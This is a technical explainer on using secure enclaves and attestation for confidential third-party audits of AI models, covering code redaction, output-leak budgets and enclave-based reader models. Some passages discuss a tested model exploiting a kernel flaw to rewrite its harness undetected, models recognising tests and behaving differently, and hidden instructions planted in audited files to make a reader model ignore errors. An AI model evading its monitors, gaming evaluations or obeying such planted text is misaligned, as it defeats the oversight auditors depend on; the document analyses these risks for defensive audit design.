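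Many systems don't yet meet this standard, and the 2026 pilot met it only in part. The operating system that ran inside the enclave is open source, Google publishes reference values for it, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so an outsider can't reproduce it. Gloria Z describes a common substitute in which a trusted builder, such as the GitHub Actions service, compiles the code and signs a statement about which source it used. This is better than relying on the provider's word, but the auditor has to trust another organisation.

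Birkholz and colleagues allow a policy to define reference values as a set or range of acceptable values, not just a single hash. Exact matching suits the application, which should not change during an audit. A minimum is better for firmware versions, because an exact match would fail after every security update.

### What the manufacturer keeps closed

The auditor can't use reproducible builds to check the lowest layers. The processor's microcode, which translates instructions into operations on the circuits, is closed source, and so is the firmware of its security processor. The auditor has to rely on Intel or AMD for both. NVIDIA supplies both the chip that measures the GPU's firmware and the reference values for those measurements, so a match shows that the firmware is NVIDIA's but not that it is free of flaws.

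Trask and colleagues give two reasons why this is tolerable. The first is that a machine can't misreport which firmware it runs. The chip derives the signing key from its secret and the firmware's security version, so older firmware can't produce the newer version's key. A verifier can therefore enforce a minimum version. The second is that every customer gets the same firmware, so a host can't prepare a special version for one victim.

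Both arguments work well against the host but less well against the manufacturer. Gloria Z observes that anyone who can certify signing keys can produce valid reports for any measurements, without owning the chip. An auditor who distrusts the manufacturer, or the government that has power over it, gains little from reading the report more closely. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could eventually let outsiders inspect more of the hardware, but those outsiders would still have to trust the factory.

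### Releasing the keys

Each side can put its secret on the machine in encrypted form before the check and release only the decryption key afterward. Birkholz and colleagues describe a use of attestation in which a model's owner does this with a model already on the device. In an audit, the provider can likewise upload encrypted weights days in advance, and the auditor can do the same with its prompts. Once the evidence passes, each side encrypts its decryption key to the public key in the report and sends it.

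The software must not load weights or accept user data until the relevant party has accepted the report. Gloria Z warns that doing so earlier leaves the secrets temporarily in a machine that nobody has checked. The safest design lets each party's own key service decide whether to accept the report, because nothing on the host can then skip the check.

### A report with two faults

Suppose an auditor has written down its policy in advance and is about to send 1,000 secret prompts to an enclave on an Intel machine with one NVIDIA GPU. Three seconds after sending a nonce, the auditor receives the following evidence.

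| Item | The auditor's policy | What the evidence shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Unbroken chain to Intel's root, none revoked | As required | Pass |
| Supplied data | Hash of the nonce and the enclave's public key | As required | Pass |
| Debug flag | Off | Off | Pass |
| Starting memory, kernel and system files | Hashes from the auditor's own rebuild | Identical | Pass |
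| Application and configuration | Hash beginning a3f0 | Hash beginning 5b92 | Fail |
| Intel module's security version | 6 or higher | 5 | Fail |
| GPU | Confidential mode, NVIDIA's reference values | As required | Pass |

The auditor withholds its key, since a single failure is enough. But the two failures call for different responses.

The auditor can't tell from the mismatched hash whether someone corrected a typing error or replaced the program, because changing even one character produces a completely different hash. The auditor asks for the event log and recomputes the register's value from its entries. The result matches the signed value, so the log is accurate. Two of the three entries, the container image and the start-up options, match the auditor's records, but the configuration file doesn't.

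The provider explains that an engineer raised the maximum length of an answer. The auditor asks for the file and hashes it. The hash matches the value in the log, which shows that this is the file the enclave loaded. The file contains the new limit, but it also contains a line that saves failed requests to an unencrypted disk for debugging, which would expose some prompts to the host. The auditor asks the provider to remove the line. Both sides approve the corrected file and calculate a new reference value from it. If the provider had refused to show the file, the auditor would have had to stop. The auditor must never copy the hash from the report into its list of expected values, because the check would then pass whatever the enclave had loaded.

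The outdated firmware is easier to identify. Version 5 is genuine Intel software, and the auditor can look up what version 6 fixed. If the flaw lets a host read protected memory, the auditor has to refuse. If it only lets someone crash the machine, the prompts aren't at risk, and a written exception might be reasonable for a small, single-use test. Gloria Z takes the stricter view that a machine should count as insecure as soon as a patch for a firmware flaw is available. This seems right for a test set meant to last for years, because updating only means some downtime for the host, while a leak could make the whole test set useless to the auditor.

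The host has to install the update. According to Intel's guide, this can require new firmware, a reboot, a new registration with Intel and new certificates. A reboot destroys the enclave, so it makes sense to update the firmware before starting the enclave with the corrected configuration file. The auditor then sends a new nonce and repeats every check, including those that passed the first time.

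### Ways in which a passed check can mislead

To judge a report, a verifier needs Intel's current list of acceptable versions and revoked certificates, but the auditor's copy may be out of date. Intel requires production systems to keep a local copy instead of requesting the list each time, and the copy currently expires after 30 days. If Intel withdraws its approval of a version the day after the download, a verifier that waits for the expiry date could keep accepting that version for another 29 days. Intel aims to issue security updates that raise the required level about twice a year. An auditor should therefore download a new copy immediately before releasing any secret, and check again if the audit runs for weeks.

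Another danger is that the verification service may have an interest in the outcome. The service reduces pages of evidence to a signed "yes", and a relying party that sees only the "yes" can't tell whether the service compared anything. In the Gemini pilot, Google was the provider and the host, and its services also signed and verified the attestation. The auditor was therefore relying on Google for assurance about Google itself, though this doesn't suggest that Google did anything wrong.

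An auditor can avoid this by doing the verification itself. Intel lets any party verify a quote at any location and publishes a software library for doing so. Trustee is an open-source alternative. If the auditor prefers a hosted service, it can ask the service to prove what software it runs. Birkholz and colleagues describe this as making the verifier act first as an attester. Intel's hosted service, Intel Trust Authority, supports something similar. Intel includes identifiers in each verdict for the parts of the service that handled it, so that customers can check those parts too. The auditor must eventually trust some verifier without having another one check it, and for most auditors a verifier on their own computer is a sensible choice.

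The hardest problem is that the signature on a report proves the chip is real but not where it is or who can open the case. This matters because some attacks require physical access, including some that extract the attestation keys. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier who cares who has the machine should trust particular devices instead of everything a manufacturer has made. For example, the machine's owner could run its own endorser that vouches only for the machines on its premises.

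An audit needs a list of approved machines before the test. Each registered Intel platform has an identifier, as do AMD chips and NVIDIA GPUs, so the auditor can reject a report from any machine that isn't on the list. Attestation can't show that the listed machines are in a known room, so the list is reliable only if someone inspects them there, matches them to their identifiers, and keeps them in place.

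### What happens after the software loads

The measurements are taken as software loads, so they describe what started and not necessarily what is running now. On the systems described here, a new report wouldn't necessarily reveal a change made to the program after it loaded. People often describe this loosely. Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, speaks of hashing every bit in the memory being run, and Trask and colleagues write of a signed hash of all the software running at any given time. Read literally, both descriptions imply that a new report would reveal any change.

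A nonce does not help, because it only shows that the chip signed the report recently. Birkholz and colleagues separate the age of the signature from the age of the values. Let $t_n$ be the time at which the verifier sent the nonce and $t_c$ the time of its check, both on the verifier's clock. Let $t_v$ be when the enclave recorded a value and $t_r$ when it produced the report, both on the enclave's clock. The value is recent enough if

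$$(t_c - t_n) + (t_r - t_v) < T$$

where $T$ is the greatest age that the verifier accepts. If the auditor completes its check five seconds after sending the nonce, the first term is five seconds. If the enclave started nine days ago, the second is nine days for everything that it measured at start-up. The verifier also has to trust the enclave for the second term, since it can't see that clock.

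Launch measurements may not reveal what happens after a protected virtual machine starts. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines. Its administrator can open a command line inside a running protected virtual machine and act there with full privileges without changing any of the launch measurements. To prevent this, they propose releasing keys only to the measured application, not to the whole virtual machine, and disabling the functions that copy a program's memory.

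Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help to evaluate very advanced models on dangerous skills such as hacking. They expect that if a model tried to change its weights, its harness (the program that runs the test) or its sandbox (the isolated area in which it acts), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt at once.

If a model finds a flaw in the kernel and rewrites part of the harness in memory, the hardware doesn't detect the change or stop the run. Nothing hashes the harness again, so the registers keep their old values. If the auditor requests another report, the chip signs those same values and the check passes. Even if a value did change, the chip has no reference values to compare it with and no instruction to stop if they differ. The verifier's computer makes that comparison, and only when the verifier asks for it. Trask and colleagues warn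 of the same problem with an administrator who logs in and edits the code after the attestation has gone out.

The launch measurement can't include the weights, because they are secret and the provider sends them only after the first check. The enclave's software can hash the weights when they arrive and add the hash to a register, but that too records only what arrived.

The claim does hold for some changes. If a model alters a program on disk and the enclave later restarts from that disk, the new measurement will differ and the parties can withhold their keys. Linux can also check each block of a read-only disk against a stored tree of hashes when reading it, and can be set to shut down on an error. If the launch measurement covers the top hash of the tree, this comes close to the behaviour Trask and colleagues describe, but the check covers only files on that disk, not programs already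 in memory.

Engineers could also measure the software repeatedly while it runs. The kernel module in Schambach and colleagues' system already hashes the running AI application and sends the result to an outside service. This would catch a model that changed only the application, but a model that controlled the kernel could make the module send the old hash. A reliable monitor has to be somewhere the model can't reach and be able to stop the test.

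An ordinary set of questions carries little risk, because the model only produces text and has no tools to attack the machine. The auditor can reduce the risk further by using a minimal operating system with no remote login or command line, and by starting a new enclave for each test. In a hacking test, the model may have the tools and skill to escape, so its commands should run in a separate virtual machine from the harness and the secret prompts. A model that breaks out of its sandbox then still has to get past another layer of isolation.

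## Approving code that the other side cannot fully read

Once both sides have checked the attestation, they know which software the enclave started with. In a double-blind evaluation, that software includes PySyft, which accepts code from each side and runs it after both approve. The launch measurements don't cover code that arrives later, such as the provider's code for running the model and the auditor's code for sending prompts and grading answers.

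Each of these programs handles the other side's secrets. The inference code has to read every prompt, and the grading code reads every answer. Trask and colleagues warn that untrusted code inside an enclave could copy a user's data and send it out. Reading the code first would help guard against this, but both programs may contain trade secrets, so each side needs a good reason to approve code it can't fully read.

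### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The provider gathers its weights and inference code, the auditor gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One side launches a GPU enclave and pays for it.
3. Each side uses PySyft's client program to request the enclave's signed measurements, and checks them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can share a mock version of its model or test set for the other to write code against.
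5. Each side uploads its secret assets and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each side receives the other's redacted code from the enclave, with confirmation that the hidden parts call only permitted functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed when submitting the code.

The side that launches the enclave gains only the ability to switch it off. Doing so partway through ends the run but doesn't expose the other side's secrets, because the key to the enclave's memory is lost too. A provider could still stop a run it had come to regret, so the two sides should agree beforehand that the auditor may report any run that ends early.

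For step 3, Trask and colleagues suggest running the client in a service such as Google Colab, which runs users' code on Google's servers. An auditor testing a Google model should use its own computer instead, since its prompts could otherwise pass through Google's machines before the client encrypts them. The secrets reach the enclave in step 5, before anyone has approved the code in step 6, so both sides rely on PySyft to keep unapproved code away from the secrets. A cautious party could withhold its decryption key until it has approved the code.

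### Writing code for hidden data

A mock asset is an invented stand-in with the same format as the real one. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used mocks in the 2024 pilot. A researcher on either side could inspect the mock model and dataset, then write and test an evaluation in ordinary Python before submitting it for approval. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes a similar project in which an outside evaluator used mock data to write code for studying a developer's private training data.

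For example, an auditor with 1,000 secret questions about pathogens could supply ten questions about house plants in the same file format. The provider could then check that its code reads the file and returns answers in the expected form. In return, the provider could supply a small public model that accepts the same commands as the real one.

Mocks can reveal secrets too. A column named after a particular toxin would reveal something about the test to the provider, and a mock model with the real layer sizes would reveal part of the architecture. Some faults also don't show up with mocks. Code that handles ten short questions may run out of memory on a very long one, and the programmer then has to find the cause without seeing the question. If the model uses a standard interface, the provider can name that interface instead of supplying a mock model.

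### Redaction with an allow-list

Trask and colleagues' solution to the problem of secret code relies on programs being made of functions, which are made of smaller functions, and eventually of pieces too elementary to contain a trade secret. If a provider writes its inference code entirely in an open-source library such as PyTorch or JAX, the code is a series of calls to public functions, and only the choice and order of the calls are secret.

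An allow-list names the functions that hidden code may call. If none of those functions can send data out of the enclave, or write it where other software will send it out, hidden code that uses only those functions can't send data out either. The provider can therefore show the auditor most of its code and redact the rest. A tool called syft-restrict checks the redacted parts against the list.

Suppose a provider wants to hide this part of its model:

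```python
def hidden_block(x, w):
    a = torch.matmul(x, w.first)
    b = torch.sigmoid(torch.matmul(x, w.second))
    return torch.mul(a, b)
```

The function multiplies its input by two tables of weights, squeezes one of the results into the range from 0 to 1, and uses it to scale the other. The auditor's reviewer would see something like this simplified program:

```python
def answer(prompt, w):
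    x = embed(prompt, w)
    x = hidden_block(x, w)    # body redacted, allow-list check passed
    return decode(x, w)
```

The reviewer can see that the prompt, converted into numbers, goes into the hidden block and that the block's result goes to `decode`, which the reviewer can read. The reviewer also has the allow-list, which includes `matmul`, `sigmoid` and `mul`. The checker examines the full function and confirms that it calls nothing outside the list, without revealing to the reviewer what the block computes. If the provider had added a line that posted `x` to a website, the check would fail.

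An auditor can hide its grading code in the same way. Trask and colleagues say that the functions on this list must have no network access and must not leak the provider's intellectual property. They don't explain how to identify such functions, which is difficult because even simple arithmetic can carry a secret into the result.

### What the allow-list assumes

The two sides have to approve individual functions, because a whole library is too broad. PyTorch, for instance, includes functions that download models from the internet or write files. The two sides also need to fix the library's exact version and make sure that nobody can replace `torch.matmul` with a different function of the same name. Even then, they cannot read all the code, because on an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch usually passes matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's own library, whose source is not public. Relying on that library adds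 little risk for an auditor who already trusts NVIDIA's hardware and firmware.

The checker must also be hard to fool. This is difficult in Python because a program can assemble a function's name while it runs, so a tool that only searches the code for forbidden names could miss the call. RestrictedPython, an older tool for limiting what Python code can do, is safer because it controls which functions the code can reach. In an example on its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a program tries to load Python's operating-system module and list the computer's files, but fails because the restricted environment doesn't contain the function that loads modules. Even so, RestrictedPython's developers were still adding checks in June 2026, when they extended its validation of parameter names to a kind it had missed.

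Trask and colleagues explain what syft-restrict is meant to guarantee but not how it analyses code, so an auditor should have it independently tested before relying on it.

PySyft's security record is another reason for caution. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) listed a critical flaw in all versions up to 0.9.5. These versions required approval before running a user's code, but didn't check it for dangerous operations and ran it inside the server's own process without proper isolation. Anyone who got a malicious function approved could take over the server. A careful reviewer might have caught such a function in readable code, but could easily miss it in a redacted section. The 2026 pilot used version 0.10, which is outside the affected range, although this alone doesn't prove that the developers fixed the flaw. Running each side's code in a separate process with no network connection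 would be safer, because a forbidden call would fail even if the checker missed it.

Proprietary kernels are harder to approve because the checker can't break them down into PyTorch calls. Companies often use these small programs, written directly for the GPU, to speed up their models. A kernel doesn't normally open an internet connection, but it could copy a prompt into memory that another program later sends out. The provider can show the kernel to the auditor, rewrite it with open-source functions, or ask the auditor to accept it unread. In the 2026 pilot, Google could not put all of Gemini's code through the allow-list, and the auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), accepted this.

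### Leaks that need no network call

Hidden code can also leak a secret through a result that both sides have agreed to release. Suppose the auditor's hidden grading function can read the model's weights. It marks 1,300 of 1,600 answers as safe, so it should return a score of 0.8125. Instead, it multiplies one of the weights, 0.0371, by a millionth and adds the product to the score. The enclave releases 0.8125000371, and the auditor can work out the weight from the last digits. The function uses only multiplication and addition, so it passes the allow-list check.

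The provider can prevent this leak by requiring the visible part of the program to round the score and give the grading function only the model's answers. A reviewer should therefore check what goes into and comes out of every hidden function. Even with rounding, a function could still leak information by changing the score, but the size of the output limits how much.

The auditor can't protect itself in the same way, because the inference code needs the prompts. If the provider sees the score, its hidden code could deliberately get certain answers wrong so that the score reveals something about the questions. Sending the score only to the auditor prevents this leak until the auditor publishes the score.

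Hidden code could also leak information through its running time. If the provider is also the host, its code could pause whenever a prompt mentioned a certain subject, and the provider could detect the pause by timing the enclave's answers. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues raise a related concern about large clusters, where the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the AI system.

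Trask and colleagues argue that redaction with an allow-list can give each side confidence in the "privacy and veracity" of the evaluation. But their argument only covers where data can go, so it gives little support to the claim about veracity. A hidden block of code that uses only permitted arithmetic could detect a safety test and make the model answer more cautiously, much as Volkswagen's software detected an emissions test. The auditor's hidden code could also grade answers unfairly without breaking the allow-list's rules.

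### Who reviews the code and who can refuse

Reviewers need to approve both the code and the conditions under which it runs. A function that reveals little in one run might reveal a lot if the auditor could run it a thousand times with different inputs. In the 2024 pilot, the researcher submitted the code with policies covering its inputs, its outputs and how it would run. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, part of PySyft's documentation, gives an example in which a function may use only one named dataset and run only once. PySyft has only a few built-in policies, and OpenMined says that data owners should combine them with manual review. An auditor who plans to replace some prompts later should ask for a policy that allows this, or each change may need another approval.

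Staff at the institute and Anthropic separately reviewed the unredacted code in 2024, and both had to approve it. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and OpenMined was still developing a way for researchers to hide their code. The model's architecture was also visible, which did no harm because the model was public.

Reviewing redacted code takes a wider range of skills. Reviewers have to trace the data through the visible code, judge the functions on the allow-list, and know what the organisation needs to keep secret. OpenMined credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with helping to make the 2026 pilots possible.

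Either side can veto any computation, and no majority or arbitrator can overrule the veto. If an auditor objects to a hidden function, the provider can reveal it, rewrite it or abandon the run. The veto protects both sides' secrets, but it also lets a provider block an audit it dislikes. The provider can't reject individual prompts because it can't see them, but it can reject the auditor's code or redactions.

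Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to allow important research that they would otherwise refuse. Even if such a law compelled a provider to take part, the two sides might still disagree about a particular redaction. They could let an independent reviewer, bound to secrecy, read the disputed function. They would again have to trust an intermediary, but one who reads a single function learns much less than one who holds the weights and the prompts.

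The 2024 pilot also gave both sides a shared log, so that they could review and verify every action recorded in the project. The log could help settle disputes about who approved a function or how often it ran. But a log of approvals and runs would not show what a hidden function did with the data.

### What reviewers found hard to understand

*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked at OpenMined, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics. Participants were interested in enclaves, but the technology did little to help their organisations interpret its guarantees or negotiate with one another. The designer's prototypes included a voting screen with a chat window, where each party could discuss and vote on code affecting its data, and a simplified view of the approval process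 for people without technical training.

According to the case study, the main difficulties were coordinating approvals, knowing how the system enforced its policies, and interpreting its technical guarantees. The study doesn't report how many people took part or test whether the prototypes helped. But participants in the 2024 pilot, where approval took far longer than the computation, had similar complaints. They found that the process exposed a lot of technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the lock icon browsers show for a secure connection. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still described this as the long-term goal.

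A lock icon would work well for attestation, because software can do that check automatically, but it would be more misleading for code approval. A browser shows a lock when the connection is encrypted, even if the website is fraudulent. Similarly, an icon for code that passed the allow-list check would also appear beside the grading function that hid a weight in the score.

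## Limiting what leaves the enclave

An audit's result depends on both the weights and the prompts, so it reveals some information about them even if both sides have read all the code. The two sides therefore have to agree on how much information the result may carry. They can set an upper limit before the run by fixing the output format, since a result that can take $N$ values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. This limit holds whatever the redacted code does, as long as the visible part of the program enforces the format.

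### Counting the bits

An example audit has 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each and answers of 500 tokens each. The model's vocabulary has $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ tokens, so each token carries up to 17 bits. The model has 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each. Its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, come to 4,096 values per token, also of 2 bytes each.

| | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
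| **Possible outputs** | | |
| One total score | $\log_2 1{,}001$ | about 10 bits |
| Pass or fail for each prompt | 1,000 × 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| Full answers | 1,000 × 500 × 17 bits | about 1 megabyte |
| One layer's activations for the answers | 1,000 × 500 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | about 4 gigabytes |
| **Secrets** | | |
| The test set | 1,000 × 100 × 17 bits | about 0.2 megabytes |
| The weights | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 gigabytes |

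The full answers are large enough to hold five copies of the test set, but less than one part in 15,000 of the weights, so a small test set leaks much more easily than a large model. Glass-box tests could leak much more of the model, because one layer's activations take up a quarter as much space as the weights, and four layers' activations would take up as much space as all of them.

These are worst-case figures, for code that uses every available bit to smuggle out data. Ordinary answers are fairly predictable, so they carry much less information. The risk also depends on who receives the answers. Answers sent only to the auditor reveal nothing new about the prompts, and the provider of a public model already sends similar answers to its customers. The provider could learn a lot about the test from the same answers, since an answer often repeats much of the question. In the 2026 pilot with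 AVERI, the auditor's own staff decrypted and graded the answers, although Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows only aggregate metrics leaving the enclave. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could not see the responses.

### Small leaks and repeated runs

A leak can be valuable even if it is a tiny part of the secret. A provider needs only one bit to learn whether the test covers a particular pathogen. The length of an activation vector reveals the width of the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) notes that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

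Encryption keys are the extreme case because leaking a few bits can expose an entire file. Suppose the provider uploaded encrypted weights and the host kept a copy. If hidden code could read the 256-bit decryption key, it could easily encode the key in 1,000 pass-or-fail grades. Anyone with both the grades and the file could then recover all 16 gigabytes of weights. The program should therefore keep keys away from any code that can affect the output, and erase them after use.

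If the enclave releases one of $N$ values in each of $K$ runs, it can reveal up to $K \log_2 N$ bits in total. A provider that tested 27 versions of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, and saw each total score would receive up to about 270 bits, or about 10 bits per score. It could learn about the test by, for example, training one version to refuse every question about explosives and checking how far the score moved. It could also keep whichever changes raised the score, tuning the model to a test it had never seen.

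An auditor can also exploit repeated tests. If it runs a test twice and changes one prompt the second time, the difference between the two totals may reveal how the model did on that prompt. A provider that agreed to release only totals may not have meant to release results for individual prompts.

### What each control costs the auditor

| Control | Example | Effect on the leak | Evidence the auditor loses |
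|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Ten scores for categories of 100 prompts, instead of 1,000 grades | 67 bits instead of 1,000 | Which prompts failed, and whether the grader made mistakes |
| Rounding | A total score to the nearest 5 percentage points | 4.4 bits instead of 10 | Small differences between models |
| Query limit | Ten runs with one total score each | 100 bits altogether | Follow-up tests once the limit is reached |
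| Noise | A random error of about three prompts in the total | Harder to infer any single grade | Precision, especially in small categories |
| Delayed release | The provider gets the score once the test set is retired | Same number of bits, but less useful for cheating | The chance to have the provider explain or fix a failure promptly |

Aggregation is probably the most limiting of these measures for the auditor. A score of 97 per cent could mean 30 scattered mistakes or 30 failures on the same dangerous subject, which would lead to very different conclusions. As a compromise, the enclave can release the total and save the full transcripts encrypted, with the key split between the two sides. If they later disagree about a score, they can open the transcripts together.

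Adding noise to the result of a large test makes it only slightly less accurate. Replacing one prompt changes the number of passes by at most one. If the enclave adds to that number random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, any given result is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with one version of the prompt as with the other. This guarantee is called differential privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/0.5 \approx 2.8$ prompts, or 0.28 percentage points on a test of 1,000 prompts. This is less than the sampling error from the choice of prompts, which is about 1.3 points for a model that passes 80 per cent of the time.

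In a category of 20 prompts, however, the same noise amounts to 14 points, which would make the score almost useless. The guarantee also weakens with each run, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up and anyone who sees several results can average the noise away. It covers only individual prompts, not the general subject of the test or the weights.

To enforce a query limit, someone must count queries across runs. An enclave that stores the count only in its own memory loses it when restarted, and the host can restart the enclave at will. The auditor and the provider can solve this by releasing their decryption keys separately for each run and each keeping their own count.

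All these controls depend on a part of the program that no hidden code can bypass. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends separating performance-heavy hardware from a minimal trusted part for tasks such as hashing, comparing and gating information. The paper is about verifying computation between parties that do not trust each other's chips, but the idea suits an audit well because a short program that checks the size and format of each result is much easier for both sides to read than the software that runs the model. The short program should also restrict error messages to fixed wording, because hidden code could otherwise use them to send extra bits.

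### Signals from inside the model

Auditors want internal signals because a model's answers can be misleading. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, sometimes without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals. It gives the example of steering, in which testers alter the activations while the model runs and watch how its behaviour changes, as in the alignment tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

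*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, describes how an enclave could give an auditor analytical signals, but not the raw weights, through a standardised "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface". The signals are meant to help detect suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed. Everything the auditor receives would pass through a governed release process that limits how much anyone could extract. The proposal also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so a provider that rejects one might accept another.

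McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a similar design published by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. It gives the auditor four kinds of access: copying activations, steering the model, recording which of the model's specialised sub-networks ("experts") handle each token, and calculating input gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input.

Some of these signals can reveal weights without containing any. Suppose that one step of the model multiplies 4,096 inputs by a square table of weights, $y = Wx$, and the auditor can record both $x$ and $y$. After 4,096 tokens with linearly independent inputs, the auditor can put the inputs into a matrix $X$ and the outputs into a matrix $Y$, and solve

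$$W = YX^{-1}$$

This takes about 67 megabytes of activations and yields almost 17 million weights. The example audit produces 500,000 tokens, over 100 times as many as the calculation needs, and the extra tokens would help cancel rounding errors. Gradients can reveal weights even more directly. If an output is $y = w \cdot x$, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $w$ itself. Real models mix such steps with others that are harder to reverse, so copying a whole model this way would be far more difficult. Still, a provider has good reason to refuse to release raw activations from neighbouring layers.

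Analysing the activations inside the enclave is safer than releasing them. For example, the auditor could supply a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether the model is being deceptive. If the enclave released one 8-bit score per answer, the output would be about 1 kilobyte instead of 4 gigabytes. However, the auditor could no longer look through the raw activations, which is how researchers often find unexpected patterns, and a score only measures what the probe was built to detect. The auditor would also have to train the probe inside the enclave, because one trained on another model's activations would not normally work.

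### How much of this exists

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* concludes that the underlying enclave technology is ready for production. The instrumentation layer has yet to be built and tested, and the proposal recommends starting with a pilot facility of limited scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise identifies a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

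Pour Demain has tested part of its design on Tinfoil's platform. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. It copied the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for Tinfoil, report that the hardware protection added 33 to 38 per cent overhead.

That figure leaves out most of the slowdown. The software that serves the model normally records the hundreds of GPU instructions needed for each token and replays them with a single command. The library's small Python programs don't run during a replay, so the library switches the recording off. The processor then has to send every instruction separately over an encrypted link. The published timings, which include a second set of measurements besides those for GLM-5.1, make it possible to separate the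 two costs:

| Setup | Without hardware protection | With hardware protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds |
| Recording off, activations copied | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds |

Copying activations made the model about 3.5 times slower without protection. With protection added, the model took almost five times as long as in normal running. Better software could avoid much of this slowdown by switching off the recording only for the layers under study, but McCann-Sayles and Verma leave that for future work.

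The claim that enclaves are ready for production is also too broad. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A machine with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory. The Pour Demain test is good evidence that the method works on a large model that fits in one such machine, but it used public weights, so no provider had to decide whether the release controls were strict enough.

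### A language model that reads the records

Some audits depend on records such as source code, training logs or users' conversations. A fixed program can count words in these records, but it can't judge whether a company did what it claims. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted intermediary. The model would have limits on its inputs and outputs, explicit rules about where information may flow, and no memory between tasks. An "auditor in a box" is such a model running inside an enclave, where it reads private records and releases only its findings.

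Limiting what leaves the enclave could ease Gloria Z's concern that strict monitoring under AI regulation could become mass surveillance. A company could use a model to search users' conversations for attempts to build weapons and report only how many it found. Somebody would still have to approve the model's instructions, since it could just as easily search for political opinions. The model might also repeat private material in its findings, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes components beyond the enclave to keep sensitive inputs confidential.

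*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype for checking private source code. The outside party's software breaks a broad question into simple ones and sends them to a language-model agent meant to run in the enclave. The agent requests files from the code's owner and looks for the answers. A filter lets it reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

Each reply carries at most 2 bits, so a budget of 40 questions limits the leak to 80 bits per session. Without a budget, the outside party could ask for a secret key one bit at a time. Four sessions would allow 320 bits, enough to leak a 256-bit key, so the budget has to cover all sessions together. Rowstron's conclusion that the budget puts such a key out of reach is true only of a single session. Seven of the 21 audits in Rowstron's tests used more than 40 questions in total, so they would have exceeded a combined budget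 of 40.

The time each reply takes could also leak information. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At that rate, forty questions would take more than 13 hours, whereas the audits in the tests took 20 to 85 minutes.

### Can anyone trust the reader?

Rowstron tested the prototype on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. For each paper, two of the five questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. The system answered "yes" to 37 of these 42 questions, and Rowstron judged the other five answers correct. When the outside party's software was given the wrong paper, chosen at random, all 42 answers were "no". This is encouraging, but an unrelated paper is much easier to spot than a subtle false claim.

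The other three questions were about the code alone, such as whether it seemed complete. Their answers should have stayed the same when the paper changed, but 18 of the 63 answers changed. Rowstron puts this at under 20 per cent, which is right only if the total includes answers to the two questions about the paper. For the three code questions alone, the share was 29 per cent.

A coding tool with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the original answers. In one project, the reader had accepted the code as complete, but the tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. Both systems used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they may also have made some of the same mistakes, which this comparison would miss.

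Rowstron emulated the enclave and its attestation because his processor lacked the necessary hardware, so the prototype did not test the enclave itself. The language model ran outside the enclave, on a commercial service that received the contents of the files. A small open model could run inside the enclave but would be worse at reading the files. Rowstron expects commercial providers to offer their best models in enclaves, which would remove this trade-off.

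A more basic objection is that the owner of the audited files controls what the reader sees, and could hide an instruction in them, such as a comment telling the reader to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that blocking such instructions would weaken the audit, and relies on deterrence instead. The owner has to submit a hash of every file at the start, and both the owner and the reader sign a running record of what the reader opens, so a successful trick leaves permanent evidence. But the owner keeps that evidence and normally does not have to share it. The outside party could ask the reader whether it noticed any hidden instructions, but a reader that has already obeyed one may not answer honestly. If the reader's weights are public, the owner can also practise on its own copy until the trick works. Choosing the reader at random from several after the files are fixed would make this harder.

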